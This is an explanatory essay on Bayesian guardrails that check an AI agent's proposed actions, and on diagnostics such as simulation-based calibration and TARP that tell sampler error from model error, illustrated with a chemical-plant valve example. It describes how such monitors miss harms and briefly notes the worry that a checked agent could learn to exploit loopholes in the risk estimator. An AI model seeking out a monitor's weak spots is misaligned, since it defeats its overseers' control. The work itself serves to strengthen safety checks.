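# Simulation-based calibration and other diagnostics that separate inference error from model error

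## Two reasons a Bayesian guardrail can miss a harm

A Bayesian guardrail is a program that checks the actions another AI system proposes and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. It uses a set of hypotheses about how the world produces the observed data. Each hypothesis implies a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail combines these probabilities, giving more weight to hypotheses that fit the data better, and blocks the action if the result exceeds a limit its designers chose.

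A Bayesian guardrail will sometimes allow an action that causes harm, and such a miss can happen for two reasons. Once the designers have stated their assumptions, Bayes' rule determines the weights, but in realistic problems nobody can compute them exactly, so the guardrail uses an approximation. If the approximation differs from the weights that the assumptions imply, the guardrail has inference error. If the assumptions are wrong and exact computation would also have allowed the action, the fault is model error. A better approximation fixes inference error but not model error. Statisticians have developed several diagnostics for approximate inference, including simulation-based calibration, which tests the method on data simulated from the model itself. The practical question is how far these diagnostics can help identify which error caused a given miss.

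### Hypotheses and their weights

Suppose an AI agent running part of a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the guardrail can use a log of past sensor readings. Hypothesis A is that the valve is sound, B that it is worn, and C that a sensor has crossed wires. A hypothesis's prior is its probability before anyone consults the log. Its likelihood is the probability of exactly this log if the hypothesis is true. Its score is the prior times the likelihood.

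| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Exact posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0090 | 0.570 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.114 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.316 | 0.90 |

The three scores add up to 0.0158. This sum is the normalising constant, Z, which is the probability of the log under the whole model. Dividing each score by Z gives the exact posterior, the probability of that hypothesis given the data. The probability of C rises from one in a hundred to nearly one in three, because the log is fifty times as likely under crossed wires as under a sound valve.

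"Exact" here means only that the arithmetic is right for the stated prior and likelihood. A bad prior has an exact posterior too.

### Samplers, amortization and GFlowNets

With three hypotheses, the whole calculation is easy to do by hand, but the number of hypotheses can grow very quickly. If each hypothesis is a diagram of which variables cause which, with no loops allowed, ten variables already permit more than four quintillion hypotheses. Scoring one of them may take little compute, but calculating Z requires scoring them all.

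Practitioners therefore use a sampler, which draws hypotheses at random from a distribution, usually written q, that is close to the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, an old family of samplers, moves step by step between hypotheses and accepts or rejects each move by comparing scores, so that Z cancels out. It can be slow, and it has to be rerun for each new dataset. For an amortized sampler, engineers train a neural network once, up front, and it then produces draws quickly, often for any dataset of the kind it was trained on.

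A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a network of this sort for discrete objects such as causal diagrams, molecules or sentences. It builds an object piece by piece. At every stage the network gives a probability to each possible next piece, and training aims to make the probability of finishing with a particular object proportional to that object's score. One common training condition applies to every construction path that ends in a hypothesis h:

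Z × (product of the forward probabilities along the path) = score(h) × (product of the backward probabilities along the path)

The forward probabilities are the probabilities of adding each piece. The backward probabilities are those of removing each piece, from the finished object h back to the empty start. Multiplying the backward probabilities along each path and summing over all the paths that lead to h gives one. Summing the equation over those paths therefore gives Z × q(h) = score(h), so q(h) = score(h) / Z, which is the posterior. Z is unknown, so the network learns a value for it along with its other parameters.

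Training enforces this condition only on the paths it visits. If training never builds C, the network can satisfy the equation on every path to A and B with a learned Z of 0.0108 instead of 0.0158, and its training loss will look perfect. C is then a missed mode, a hypothesis with substantial posterior mass that the sampler rarely or never draws.

### The average rule and the cautious rule

What a guardrail of this kind could promise is the subject of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They treat harm as a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the hypothesis, the context (including the proposed action) and the data. The most natural rule averages the harm probabilities over the posterior:

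P(harm | action, data) = sum over h of P(h | data) × P(harm | action, data, h)

For the valve this gives 0.570 × 0.01 + 0.114 × 0.05 + 0.316 × 0.90, or about 0.296. This is above the limit of 0.10, so the guardrail blocks the action. In practice the weights come from a sampler, so the guardrail draws some number of hypotheses from q and averages their harm probabilities.

An average can understate the danger when the true hypothesis has a minority of the weight. If the sensor does have crossed wires, the chance of harm is 0.90, three times the average. A guardrail with a limit of 0.30 would have let the valve open. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues also study cautious rules, which use the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that are still plausible.

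Their main version ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and goes down the list, keeping a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. The guardrail blocks the action if any kept hypothesis gives a harm probability above the limit. Its caution depends on choosing α small enough. In the valve example, the order is A, C, B. With α at 0.1, all three are kept and the rule uses a harm probability of 0.90. With α at 0.4, only A is kept, so the rule uses 0.01 and the guardrail is more permissive than one that uses the average.

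Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives a threshold for α. Let δ be the probability of failure that the designers will tolerate. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest harm probability among the kept hypotheses, at any time or in any context. This holds even if the observations are not independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

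The proof begins with the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability, which does not grow in expectation as data from that hypothesis arrive. A positive quantity with that property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never drops below δ times its prior. This bound is above α, and the running total cannot exceed one, so the true hypothesis stays on the list. The highest harm probability on the list is then at least as high as the true harm probability.

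The bound assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Even then, the right α depends on the prior probability of the true hypothesis, and the designers do not know which hypothesis that is. If C is true and δ is 0.1, α has to be below 0.001. If the designers had given crossed wires a prior of one in a hundred thousand, α would have to be a thousand times smaller, which would keep many more alarming hypotheses on the list and block many more harmless actions.

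The proposition also applies to the exact posterior, which a working guardrail does not have. Bengio and colleagues remark that approximating the list of kept hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. A hypothesis with posterior mass 0.001 barely moves an average and turns up about once in a thousand draws, but it can determine a maximum by itself. They list the effect of approximation error as an open problem, because a learned predictor will be imperfect and nobody yet knows how to correct conservatively for its dangerous mistakes. They also worry that the agent whose actions the guardrail checks might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If that happened, the guardrail's errors would be concentrated in the actions the agent proposes instead of occurring at random.

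### How far anyone has built one

The 2024 paper tested its rules only on a simulated gambling problem with ten possible actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) made the guardrail one use of the Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without goals of its own. The guardrail estimates the probability that a candidate action will lead to harm and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold. A full version, with a more robust Bayesian world model and inference engine, is a long-term aim. The conditional probability of harm is undefined when a query starts from a premise whose probability is effectively zero, so the paper suggests that the guardrail reject such queries.

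The most developed account comes from LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. Its July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets out a formal safety argument and describes a trained Predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from releasing it exceed those from withholding it by at least a set threshold.

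This paper separates the two sources of error. The exact posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior, while the Predictor's approximation to that posterior is limited by compute. In the limit of unlimited training, an appendix reduces the safety case to two conditions: the Predictor must converge to the exact posterior, and a guardrail that used the exact posterior must be safe enough throughout its deployment. The paper assumes both. Its main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors line up to permit some particular harm, and does not cover ordinary errors from lack of data or compute.

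Bengio and colleagues call the inference error that matters most here a failure of "epistemic caution". At a chosen level ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it puts the probability below ρ/2 while the exact posterior puts it above ρ, or if it puts the probability above 1 − ρ/2 while the exact posterior puts it below 1 − ρ. They show that such failures become rare with enough training if the Predictor converges as assumed. This result concerns the mass of such questions, so after any finite amount of training the Predictor may still be overconfident on individual questions. They leave quantifying the remaining computational uncertainty and validating the system by experiment to future work. For the first stage of the pipeline, which turns raw text into attributed statements, the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

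In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million in funding from Canada and Germany and said in the release that its Scientist AI "is expected to provide guardrails" for today's frontier models. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, describes the immediate goal as a tool that could attach to existing commercial models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine piece from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. That same month, LawZero still described guardrails as an expectation on its research page. No guardrail of this design has been deployed, so there are no real misses to investigate, and the causes of a miss are easier to study in a small example anyway.

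### What can go wrong with the valve

Return to the plant, and suppose that C is true. Exact inference with the original numbers gives 0.296 and blocks the action.

If the sampler misses C altogether, the draws split five to one between A and B, whose scores are still 0.0090 and 0.0018. The estimated harm is then 0.017, and the guardrail admits the action. This is purely inference error, because the prior, likelihood and harm probabilities are all correct. The gap between 0.017 and 0.296 would count as a failure of epistemic caution at a ρ of 0.1. The guardrail can also fail when the sampler only underweights C. If the sampler keeps A and B in proportion, any weight on C below about 0.094, against the correct 0.316, brings the estimated harm under the limit. Even a perfect sampler can miss C by chance when the sample is small. With only ten draws, it will include no C about 2% of the time.

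Model error comes in three forms. In one, the prior includes C but gives it too little probability. Suppose the designers give C a prior probability of 0.00001 and add the difference to B. Exact inference then gives C a posterior probability of about 0.0005 and estimates the harm at 0.018. More data can often fix this. If the plant produced more logs that were equally strong evidence, and independent of the first given the hypothesis, each would multiply the odds of C against A by fifty. After three logs in all, the estimated harm would reach about 0.40 and the guardrail would block.

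However, data cannot correct some misplaced priors. Bengio and colleagues describe two hypotheses that differ only in whether the harm variable stands for actual harm or for harm that the recording system registers. As long as the recorder works, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors no matter how much data comes in.

Another form of model error is to leave the hypothesis out altogether. If C is removed and B has a prior of 0.10, exact inference returns 0.017. Extra logs will not help, because they move the weight from A to B, whose harm probability is 0.05, and the estimate never exceeds that. More generally, according to the 2024 paper, if observations are independent and the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of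 how badly one distribution predicts data from another. Closeness in this sense concerns the data the model has to predict, so a hypothesis can be the closest and still give the wrong probability of harm.

The remaining form is a wrong likelihood. For example, the model of a miswired sensor might assume far less noise than real sensors have, and so give the log a probability of 0.0005 under C instead of 0.50. The score of C then falls to 0.000005, the same as with the wrong prior, because the posterior depends only on the product of the prior and the likelihood. The estimated harm is 0.017.

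| What is wrong | Weight on C | Average rule | Cautious rule (α = 0.0009) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.316 | 0.296 | 0.90 | Block |
| Sampler never draws C | 0 | 0.017 | 0.05 | Admit |
| Prior of C is 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.018 | 0.05 | Admit |
| C absent from the prior | 0 | 0.017 | 0.05 | Admit |
| Likelihood of C is 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 0.05 | Admit |
| Harm under C put at 0.02 | 0.316 | 0.018 | 0.05 | Admit |

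The sampler's failure, the low prior on C and the missing hypothesis lead to estimates within about 0.001 of one another, so nobody could identify the cause from the estimate. The cautious rule doesn't help with this. With an α of 0.0009, which is small enough to satisfy the proposition for C's original prior and a δ of 0.1, the rule uses a figure of 0.05 in every faulty case. A smaller α would return C to the list where its prior or likelihood was too low, but no α can return a hypothesis that the sampler never draws or the prior leaves out.

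The error in the last row of the table is neither of the kinds defined so far. The posterior is correct, with nearly a third of its mass on crossed wires, but someone, or some learned component, has put the probability of harm from opening the valve under C at 0.02 when it should be 0.90. The 2024 paper allows for this when it says that a language model might generate the specification of harm, "perhaps unreliably". A check that only tests whether the sampler matches the posterior over hypotheses would miss this error.

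Finally, a guardrail can miss a harm even when its model and inference are both correct. If it admits 1,000 actions, each with a true harm probability of 0.017, about 17 will cause harm on average. Risks that look tolerable one at a time also add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent which takes 25 actions in a row, each with a harm probability of 0.1, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. The data can also be misleading. Even with crossed wires, the plant will occasionally produce a log that looks like the work of a sound valve, and exact inference from the right model will then be justified in letting the valve open.

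## Simulation-based calibration step by step

In the valve example, comparison with the exact posterior showed that a sampler that never drew C was wrong. The designers of a working guardrail do not have the exact posterior, but they can choose a hypothesis, simulate a log from it, and compare the sampler's draws with the hypothesis they chose. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) sets up this comparison so that a correct sampler must produce a known result.

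One simulated dataset is not enough to check an inference program. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows why with a quantity that has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, measured once with noise of variance 1. Its true value is 0, but the measurement is 2.1, which is extreme but plausible. The exact posterior is centred at 1.05, so a correct program seems to have missed the true value. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives a posterior with the same centre, but so wide that 0 lies well inside it. The faulty program therefore looks better than the correct one on this dataset. To avoid this problem, SBC uses many true values drawn from the prior, so that values come up as often as the model assumes.

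### The identity behind the test

Bayes' rule comes from writing the probability of a hypothesis h together with data y in two ways:

prior(h) × P(y | h) = P(y) × posterior(h | y)

The left side describes a simulator, which draws a hypothesis from the prior and then draws data from that hypothesis. The right side describes the reverse order, which draws data from their overall distribution under the model and then draws a hypothesis from the exact posterior for those data. The two products are equal, so both orders generate pairs (h, y) with the same distribution. The hypothesis that generated a simulated dataset is therefore one draw from the exact posterior for that dataset, even if nobody can compute that posterior.

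Counting shows the same thing for the valve. Suppose the designers run the simulator a million times. It draws A about 900,000 times, and about 9,000 of those runs produce this exact log. It draws B about 90,000 times, with about 1,800 runs producing the log, and C about 10,000 times, with about 5,000 producing it. C is therefore the true hypothesis in about 5,000 of the 15,800 runs that produce the log, or 31.6%, which is its exact posterior probability.

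Given a simulated dataset, the sampler produces M draws. If the sampler is correct, those draws and the true hypothesis are M + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. So if we sort all of them by a number computed from each, the true hypothesis is equally likely to be in any of the M + 1 positions.

### The procedure

The number used for sorting is the test quantity. For a guardrail, an obvious choice is the harm probability that a hypothesis gives for a particular action. For causal diagrams, it could be the number of arrows. The procedure is then:

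1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that hypothesis.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset and take M draws.
4. Compute the test quantity for the true hypothesis and for each draw, and count the draws with a lower value than the truth. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to M.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and check whether the ranks are uniform.

Discrete hypotheses need one more rule, because several draws will often tie with the truth. Suppose M is 9, the test quantity is the harm probability, and the sampler returns A five times, B once and C three times. If the truth is A, no draw is lower, so the rank is 0. Even a perfect sampler would give that rank every time A was the truth, and the ranks would not be uniform. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by breaking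 ties at random. They count the draws that equal the truth, pick a whole number from 0 to that count with equal probability, and add it to the rank. In this example, the rank could be anything from 0 to 5 if the truth is A, and from 6 to 9 if it is C. With this rule, a correct sampler gives uniform ranks for discrete hypotheses too.

Markov chain Monte Carlo needs another adjustment because successive draws are correlated. They tend to fall on the same side of the true value, so the ranks pile up at both ends even when the chain is sampling the right distribution. Talts and colleagues correct for this by thinning the chain. If 1,000 correlated draws carry as much information about the test quantity as 100 independent ones, they keep every tenth draw. With several test quantities, they thin according to the one about which the draws carry the least information. Independent draws from a trained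 network do not need thinning.

The idea of testing a sampler this way is older than the name. Geweke (2004) used the related fact that averaging the exact posterior over datasets simulated from the model gives back the prior. Geweke's method ran a chain that alternated between drawing hypotheses given data and data given hypotheses, then compared the sampled hypotheses with the prior. Such a chain can take a long time to converge, and the comparison is unreliable until it does. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) dropped this alternating chain and computed the quantile of each true value within its own posterior sample. But a sample of M draws allows only M + 1 different quantiles, and their test treated the quantiles as continuous. When Talts and colleagues applied the test to a linear regression that the statistical program Stan fits very accurately, it falsely indicated serious problems. They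 replaced quantiles with ranks, which are uniform for any number of draws.

Talts and colleagues justified simulation-based calibration (SBC) by Geweke's result that correct posteriors, averaged over simulated datasets, equal the prior. Modrák and colleagues later proved that meeting this condition is not equivalent to passing SBC. For a given test quantity, a wrong posterior can do either without the other.

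### Reading the ranks

The usual plot is a histogram of the ranks, and its shape helps identify the fault. If the sampler's draws are too close together, the true value will often lie below or above all of them, so the ranks pile up at 0 and M and the histogram is U-shaped. This shape suggests an overconfident sampler, although leftover correlation between draws produces a similar one. If the draws are too spread out, the true value tends to fall in the middle and the histogram has a hump. If the draws are too high on average, the true value tends to rank low and the histogram slopes down to the right. If they are too low, it slopes up.

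When the test quantity is harm probability, the upward slope is the one that should worry a guardrail's designers, because it means the true hypothesis tends to be more dangerous than those the sampler draws.

No histogram of real ranks is perfectly flat, so Talts and colleagues add a band that should contain each bin's count 99% of the time if the ranks are uniform. They suggest choosing bins that each hold about 20 ranks. With 1,000 simulations and 50 bins, the band runs from about 10 to 32, and on average one bin in a hundred will fall outside it by chance.

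"Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration" reports tests of the method on several faults. In one test, the coefficient of a regression was simulated from a prior with a standard deviation of 10, but the model was fitted with a prior whose standard deviation was 1. The histogram was U-shaped, as expected, because the fitted posterior was too narrow for the values that had generated the data. Another test used automatic differentiation variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. It badly underestimated the slope of a simple linear regression, which the histogram clearly showed. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method, passed the check on that regression but gave biased draws for a hierarchical model whose posterior narrows into a funnel. Rewriting the model in a form that is easier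 to sample removed the bias.

Small errors can leave every bar of the histogram within its band. They are easier to see in a plot of the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF), the share of simulations whose rank is at or below each value, because small excesses in neighbouring bins add up. If the ranks are uniform, the ECDF rises in a straight line, apart from random variation. Talts and colleagues tested a fast approximation called INLA on 1,000 simulations from a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Every bar of the histogram was inside its band, but the ECDF showed slightly too many low ranks.

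Modrák and colleagues use a numerical version of this plot. For each possible rank, they count the simulations whose rank fell below it and calculate how improbable that count would be if the ranks were uniform. The probability of the most improbable count is the score for the whole run. They reject uniformity if a correct sampler would score lower only 5% of the time.

### What the test quantity can hide

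A correct sampler passes SBC for every test quantity, but an incorrect sampler can also pass for some of them. The simplest example is a sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true hypothesis is also drawn from the prior, so the ranks are uniform for any test quantity that depends only on the hypothesis. Modrák and colleagues prove more generally that a sampler that uses only part of the data, but uses it correctly, passes for every test quantity that ignores the rest.

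This gap is serious for a guardrail. In the valve example, a sampler that always returned the prior would estimate the probability of harm as 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0225, whereas the exact posterior gives 0.296. The guardrail would therefore open the valve. SBC with harm probability as its only test quantity would not detect the error, however many simulations the designers ran.

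Errors can also cancel across datasets. Suppose a sampler overstates the harm for logs from old valves and understates it for logs from new ones. The first error produces too many low ranks and the second too many high ranks, and if they balance, the overall histogram is flat. But according to Modrák and colleagues' Theorem 5, if the sampler gets the distribution of the test quantity wrong, the ranks are not uniform within at least one subset of the simulated datasets, even when the overall histogram is flat.

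Letting the test quantity depend on the data is usually better than splitting the simulations into groups and checking each one, which leaves fewer simulations per test and requires more tests. If the designers multiply the harm probability by −1 for logs from old valves, the ranks in that group reverse, and the two errors add up instead of cancelling in a single test that uses all the simulations.

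Nobody knows in advance which logs to treat this way, but one test quantity, the density ratio, works for any error. It is the exact posterior probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that the sampler gives it. Hypotheses that the sampler underweights have high ratios. The true hypothesis comes from the exact posterior, so it is more likely than the sampler's draws to be one of these. This pushes its rank upwards on every dataset where the sampler is wrong, so errors on different datasets cannot cancel. Modrák and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that a sampler passes SBC with the density ratio if and only if it matches the exact posterior, except possibly on a set of cases with probability zero.

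For the log in the example, the sampler that never draws C gives A and B weights of about 0.833 and 0.167, so the ratio is 0.684 for both and infinite for C. Therefore, whenever C is the truth, it ranks above every draw.

The density ratio is impractical because computing it requires the exact posterior. Modrák and colleagues instead recommend the joint likelihood of the whole dataset, which is an important part of the ratio. For the sampler that returns the prior, the density ratio is the likelihood divided by Z. Z is the same for every hypothesis once the dataset is fixed, so the likelihood and the ratio produce identical ranks.

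### How many simulations it takes to find a fault

A theorem about detection in the limit does not establish how much computation a designer needs, so Modrák and colleagues tested this by planting faults in a small model with a known posterior. The hypothesis is a pair of unknown means, and the two components have a correlation of 0.8. The data are three noisy observations of the pair, except where the table gives another number.

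| Planted fault | Ranks of the two means | Ranks of the joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler returns the prior | Pass | Fail after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one of 3 observations | Pass | Fail reliably after about 20 |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | Pass | Small discrepancy even after 1,000 |
| Each mean correct, correlation lost | Pass | Fail relatively quickly, before any other quantity |
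| Errors built to cancel across datasets | Pass | Fail only after many simulations |
| Small random bias in each mean | Fail eventually | Fail noticeably sooner |

Checking only the ranks of the means would have missed five of these six faults. Some of them are ordinary. An indexing mistake in the code can drop an observation, and a common kind of variational inference loses correlations by design because it treats the parameters as independent.

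When the sampler ignored one of 20 observations, the posterior was nearly right, so the joint likelihood gave little sign of the fault. The likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed it fairly quickly, but this check is useful only if the designers already suspect a particular sensor reading or piece of code. For the sampler with cancelling errors, the absolute value of a mean exposed the fault at once because it turned some low ranks into high ones. Modrák and colleagues had to construct that sampler carefully and could not find a plausible way for it to arise by accident.

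They also describe a fault that arose by accident. Users of Stan wanted to sample lists of fractions in increasing order that sum to one, and one proposed solution had an exponent off by one in its change-of-variables formula. The estimates were only somewhat biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the error, but SBC found it. This time the joint likelihood was slow to expose the error. The smallest fraction in the list and the log of the prior density exposed it fastest, because the mistake affected the prior.

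For everyday use, Modrák and colleagues recommend checking the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and perhaps a few quantities that matter for the application, such as particular predictions. Each extra quantity adds a chance of a false alarm, and correcting for this makes the whole check less sensitive. No finite list excludes every wrong sampler, but as the list grows, the wrong samplers that remain become increasingly contrived.

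That is more reassuring for ordinary software than for a guardrail. An accidental bug is unlikely to produce errors that balance across datasets, but a guardrail's errors can be dangerous without balancing perfectly. If they are small on average but large for a few unusual logs, SBC may need a great many simulations to find them. Bengio and colleagues worry about an agent that learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator, and such an agent would search for those logs.

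### Amortization makes the test cheap

The main practical objection to SBC used to be the amount of computation it requires. A statistician who wants to analyse one dataset must first run the sampler on hundreds or thousands of simulated ones. *Simulation-based calibration*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, remarks that people may not want to occupy their cluster with 1,000 parallel simulations. An amortized sampler avoids most of this computation because it has already been trained. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library for such samplers and says that amortization makes SBC routine. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) presents another library with SBC and several related tests built in.

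This advantage applies only to networks that work across the whole range of simulated data. Some methods save computation by training in rounds that concentrate on one observed dataset. A network trained this way may be inaccurate on other datasets, so its performance on fresh datasets from the full prior is weak evidence of its accuracy on the observed one.

Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, applies SBC to a problem where the strength of gravity and the drag on a feather are inferred from the time the feather takes to fall. Delaunoy trained four neural methods on the same 10,000 simulations and ran SBC on each with 1,000 test datasets, 100 draws per dataset and the product of the two parameters as the test quantity. Three of the four failed at the 1% level, including neural posterior estimation, which learns the posterior directly (p = 0.000033). Neural ratio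 estimation, which learns how much more probable the data are under given parameter values than on average, passed (p = 0.22).

The method that failed was closer to the exact posterior by another measure. Delaunoy also compared the log of the probability density that each method gave to the true parameters, averaged over test datasets. A higher average means a sampler closer to the exact posterior. The method that failed scored 1.55, and the method that passed scored 0.897. A p-value measures how strong the evidence is that a sampler is not exact, not how far from exact it is. A poor approximation can also pass if its faults do not affect the chosen test quantity.

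The blog post similarly criticizes SBC for testing whether a sampler is exactly correct, since almost no sampler is, and favors measuring how bad the miscalibration is. This problem is more pressing when simulations are quick to run, because with enough of them nearly every trained network will fail for some test quantity. To tell whether a failure matters, the designers of a guardrail would need to translate it into an error in the estimated probability of harm.

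### Joint coverage and TARP

SBC reduces each hypothesis to one number at a time. Other tests use all the parameters together, and most of them check coverage. A 90% credible region is a set of hypotheses that contains 90% of the sampler's probability. If the sampler is correct, such regions contain the true hypothesis in 90% of simulations, and likewise for every other percentage. The usual choice is the smallest such region, which consists of the hypotheses where the sampler's density is highest.

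Delaunoy's thesis reports a large benchmark that applied this test to neural and older methods. Every method could produce regions that were too small. Delaunoy argues that overly large regions do much less harm in science, because wrongly ruling out a true theory is worse than failing to rule out a false one.

This argument does not directly apply to a guardrail that averages. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sampler that returns the prior has perfect coverage for these regions. The region is the same whatever the data are, and because the truth is drawn from the prior, the truth falls inside a 90% region 90% of the time. This sampler counts as conservative by Delaunoy's definition, but in the valve example it would still allow the action, because vagueness about the hypothesis weakens the evidence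 for C.

Lemos and colleagues propose a different test, TARP ("tests of accuracy with random points"). For each simulated dataset, they pick a reference point in the space of hypotheses and compute the share of the sampler's draws that are closer to it than the truth is. If the sampler is correct, this share is uniform between zero and one, apart from the coarseness that comes from using a finite number of draws. The method needs only draws, so it also works for networks whose probability density is hard to compute. It is in effect SBC with the distance to a reference point as the test quantity.

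They prove in Theorem 3 that the estimated posterior is correct if its coverage is correct at every level and for every rule that sets the reference point as a function of the data. They also assume continuous densities and a sampler that gives some probability to every region where the exact posterior does. A sampler that misses a mode can violate that last assumption.

The reference points need to depend on the data, because otherwise the distance to them is a data-free test quantity and a sampler that returns the prior will pass. A designer can place them near a rough estimate computed from each dataset. Even then, a real run tries only one or a few rules for placing points, while the theorem requires all of them. For discrete hypotheses such as causal diagrams, the designer also has to define distance, and ties will be common.

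Users plot the share of simulations in which the truth falls inside the region against the expected share. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) uses TARP to check a network used to study exploding stars, and interprets a curve below the diagonal as overconfidence and one above it as underconfidence. This interpretation works when the curve stays on one side of the diagonal. However, if the reference points lie far from the draws, an overconfident sampler can produce a curve that crosses the diagonal, because the truth is then often closer to the reference point than nearly all the draws or farther away than nearly all of them.

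Another option is to train a classifier. In the version Delaunoy describes, the classifier receives pairs of a hypothesis and a dataset and predicts whether the hypothesis is the true one or a draw from the sampler. If the sampler is exact, no classifier can do better than chance. An ideal classifier's output would rise with the density ratio, so training the classifier amounts to approximating the quantity in Modrák and colleagues' Theorem 6. A weak classifier will miss faults that a better one would find.

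### Where the fault lies when a sampler fails

An SBC run checks whether the code that simulates the data, the code that defines the model for the sampler, and the sampling algorithm agree. A pass means that the run found no disagreement. A failure means that at least one part does not match the others, and Modrák and colleagues stress that SBC alone cannot show which. In the regression test with two different priors, the ranks were wrong even though the computation was exact. SBC is therefore most informative when people already trust some of the parts. A failure points to the algorithm if they trust both pieces of code, and to the model code if they trust the algorithm and the simulator. Checking the model code is the more common use in practice, according to the blog post.

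A network trained directly on simulated pairs has no separate model code, because it learns everything about the model from the simulator. If the simulator has a bug, the network learns the posterior of the faulty simulator, and it can still pass simulation-based calibration because the test data come from the same simulator. A GFlowNet that trains on scores has a score function separate from the simulator, so a disagreement between the two can show up in the ranks.

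SBC also needs an explicit prior to draw hypotheses from and a way to simulate data from those hypotheses, and it takes both as given. Suppose inference is exact in the valve example. The ranks are uniform if the simulator and the scores both give C a prior probability of 0.00001, both leave C out, or both use the same wrong likelihood. They are also uniform if the probability of harm under C is wrongly set to 0.02, because that number applies equally to the true hypothesis and to the draws. In all four cases the guardrail admits the dangerous action, yet it passes SBC unless someone deliberately simulates the data from a different model.

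Passing SBC does not guarantee that the sampler will be accurate on real data. A Markov chain that converges gives the posterior of the assumed model whatever the data look like. But as Kühmichel and colleagues point out, a network's estimate can deviate from that posterior when the data are unlike its training simulations. SBC also draws its test cases from the prior. If the prior is broad, most of the simulated logs may be nothing like the one the guardrail has to judge, and a hypothesis with a prior of 0.01, such as C, is true in only about ten of every thousand simulations.

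## Calibration for the data at hand and for rare hypotheses

Suppose a sampler drops C on every log. Averaged over the logs the model simulates, the exact posterior probability of C equals its prior, 0.01, so the sampler misplaces 1% of the probability on average. That figure is the same however dangerous C is. On the log from the example, though, the sampler misplaces 31.6%, and the estimated harm falls from 0.296 to 0.017. SBC averages over every simulated log, and this log makes up about 1.6% of them.

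### How many simulations a rare hypothesis needs

SBC gives little information about C until the simulator draws it. If C has a prior of 0.01, about 300 simulations give a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If the prior is 0.00001, the same chance requires about 300,000. According to the practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), SBC typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 simulations to give reliable results. With the smaller prior, even 10,000 simulations would have less than a 10% chance of including C.

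Exposing the fault also takes more than one draw of C. Suppose the test quantity is 1 if a hypothesis is C and 0 otherwise, and M is 99, so each of the 100 possible ranks should come up 1% of the time. If the truth is C, which happens in 1% of simulations, it ranks above all 99 draws from a sampler that always drops C. If the truth is A or B, all the values tie, and random tie-breaking gives the truth the top rank 1% of the time. The top rank therefore has probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, so it comes up about 20 times in 1,000 simulations instead of 10. With that many simulations, a test of that one rank with a 1% false alarm rate would catch the fault only about 60% of the time.

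For a hypothesis the designers can name, counting draws works better. Over all the simulated logs, the share of a correct sampler's draws that are C equals C's prior on average. With a prior of 0.01 and 1,000 simulations of 99 draws each, a correct sampler returns C about 990 times, while the faulty sampler never does. With a prior of 0.00001, a correct sampler would return C only about once, so finding no draws of C would be very weak evidence of a fault.

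A rare hypothesis matters on only a small fraction of logs. If the posterior probability of C averages 0.00001 over the simulated logs, C can have a posterior probability of 0.1 or more on at most one log in 10,000. A guardrail could be badly wrong on every one of those logs and still pass an ordinary SBC run.

### Simulating harmful hypotheses on purpose

Designers who worry about crossed wires can simulate them more often. Suppose they draw C half the time and keep A and B in their original ratio of ten to one. C is then the truth in about 98% of the simulations that produce the log from the example. A sampler that is correct for the original prior still gives C a posterior probability of 31.6%. The true hypothesis will therefore usually be more dangerous than the sampler's draws, and the sampler will fail the calibration check even though it is correct.

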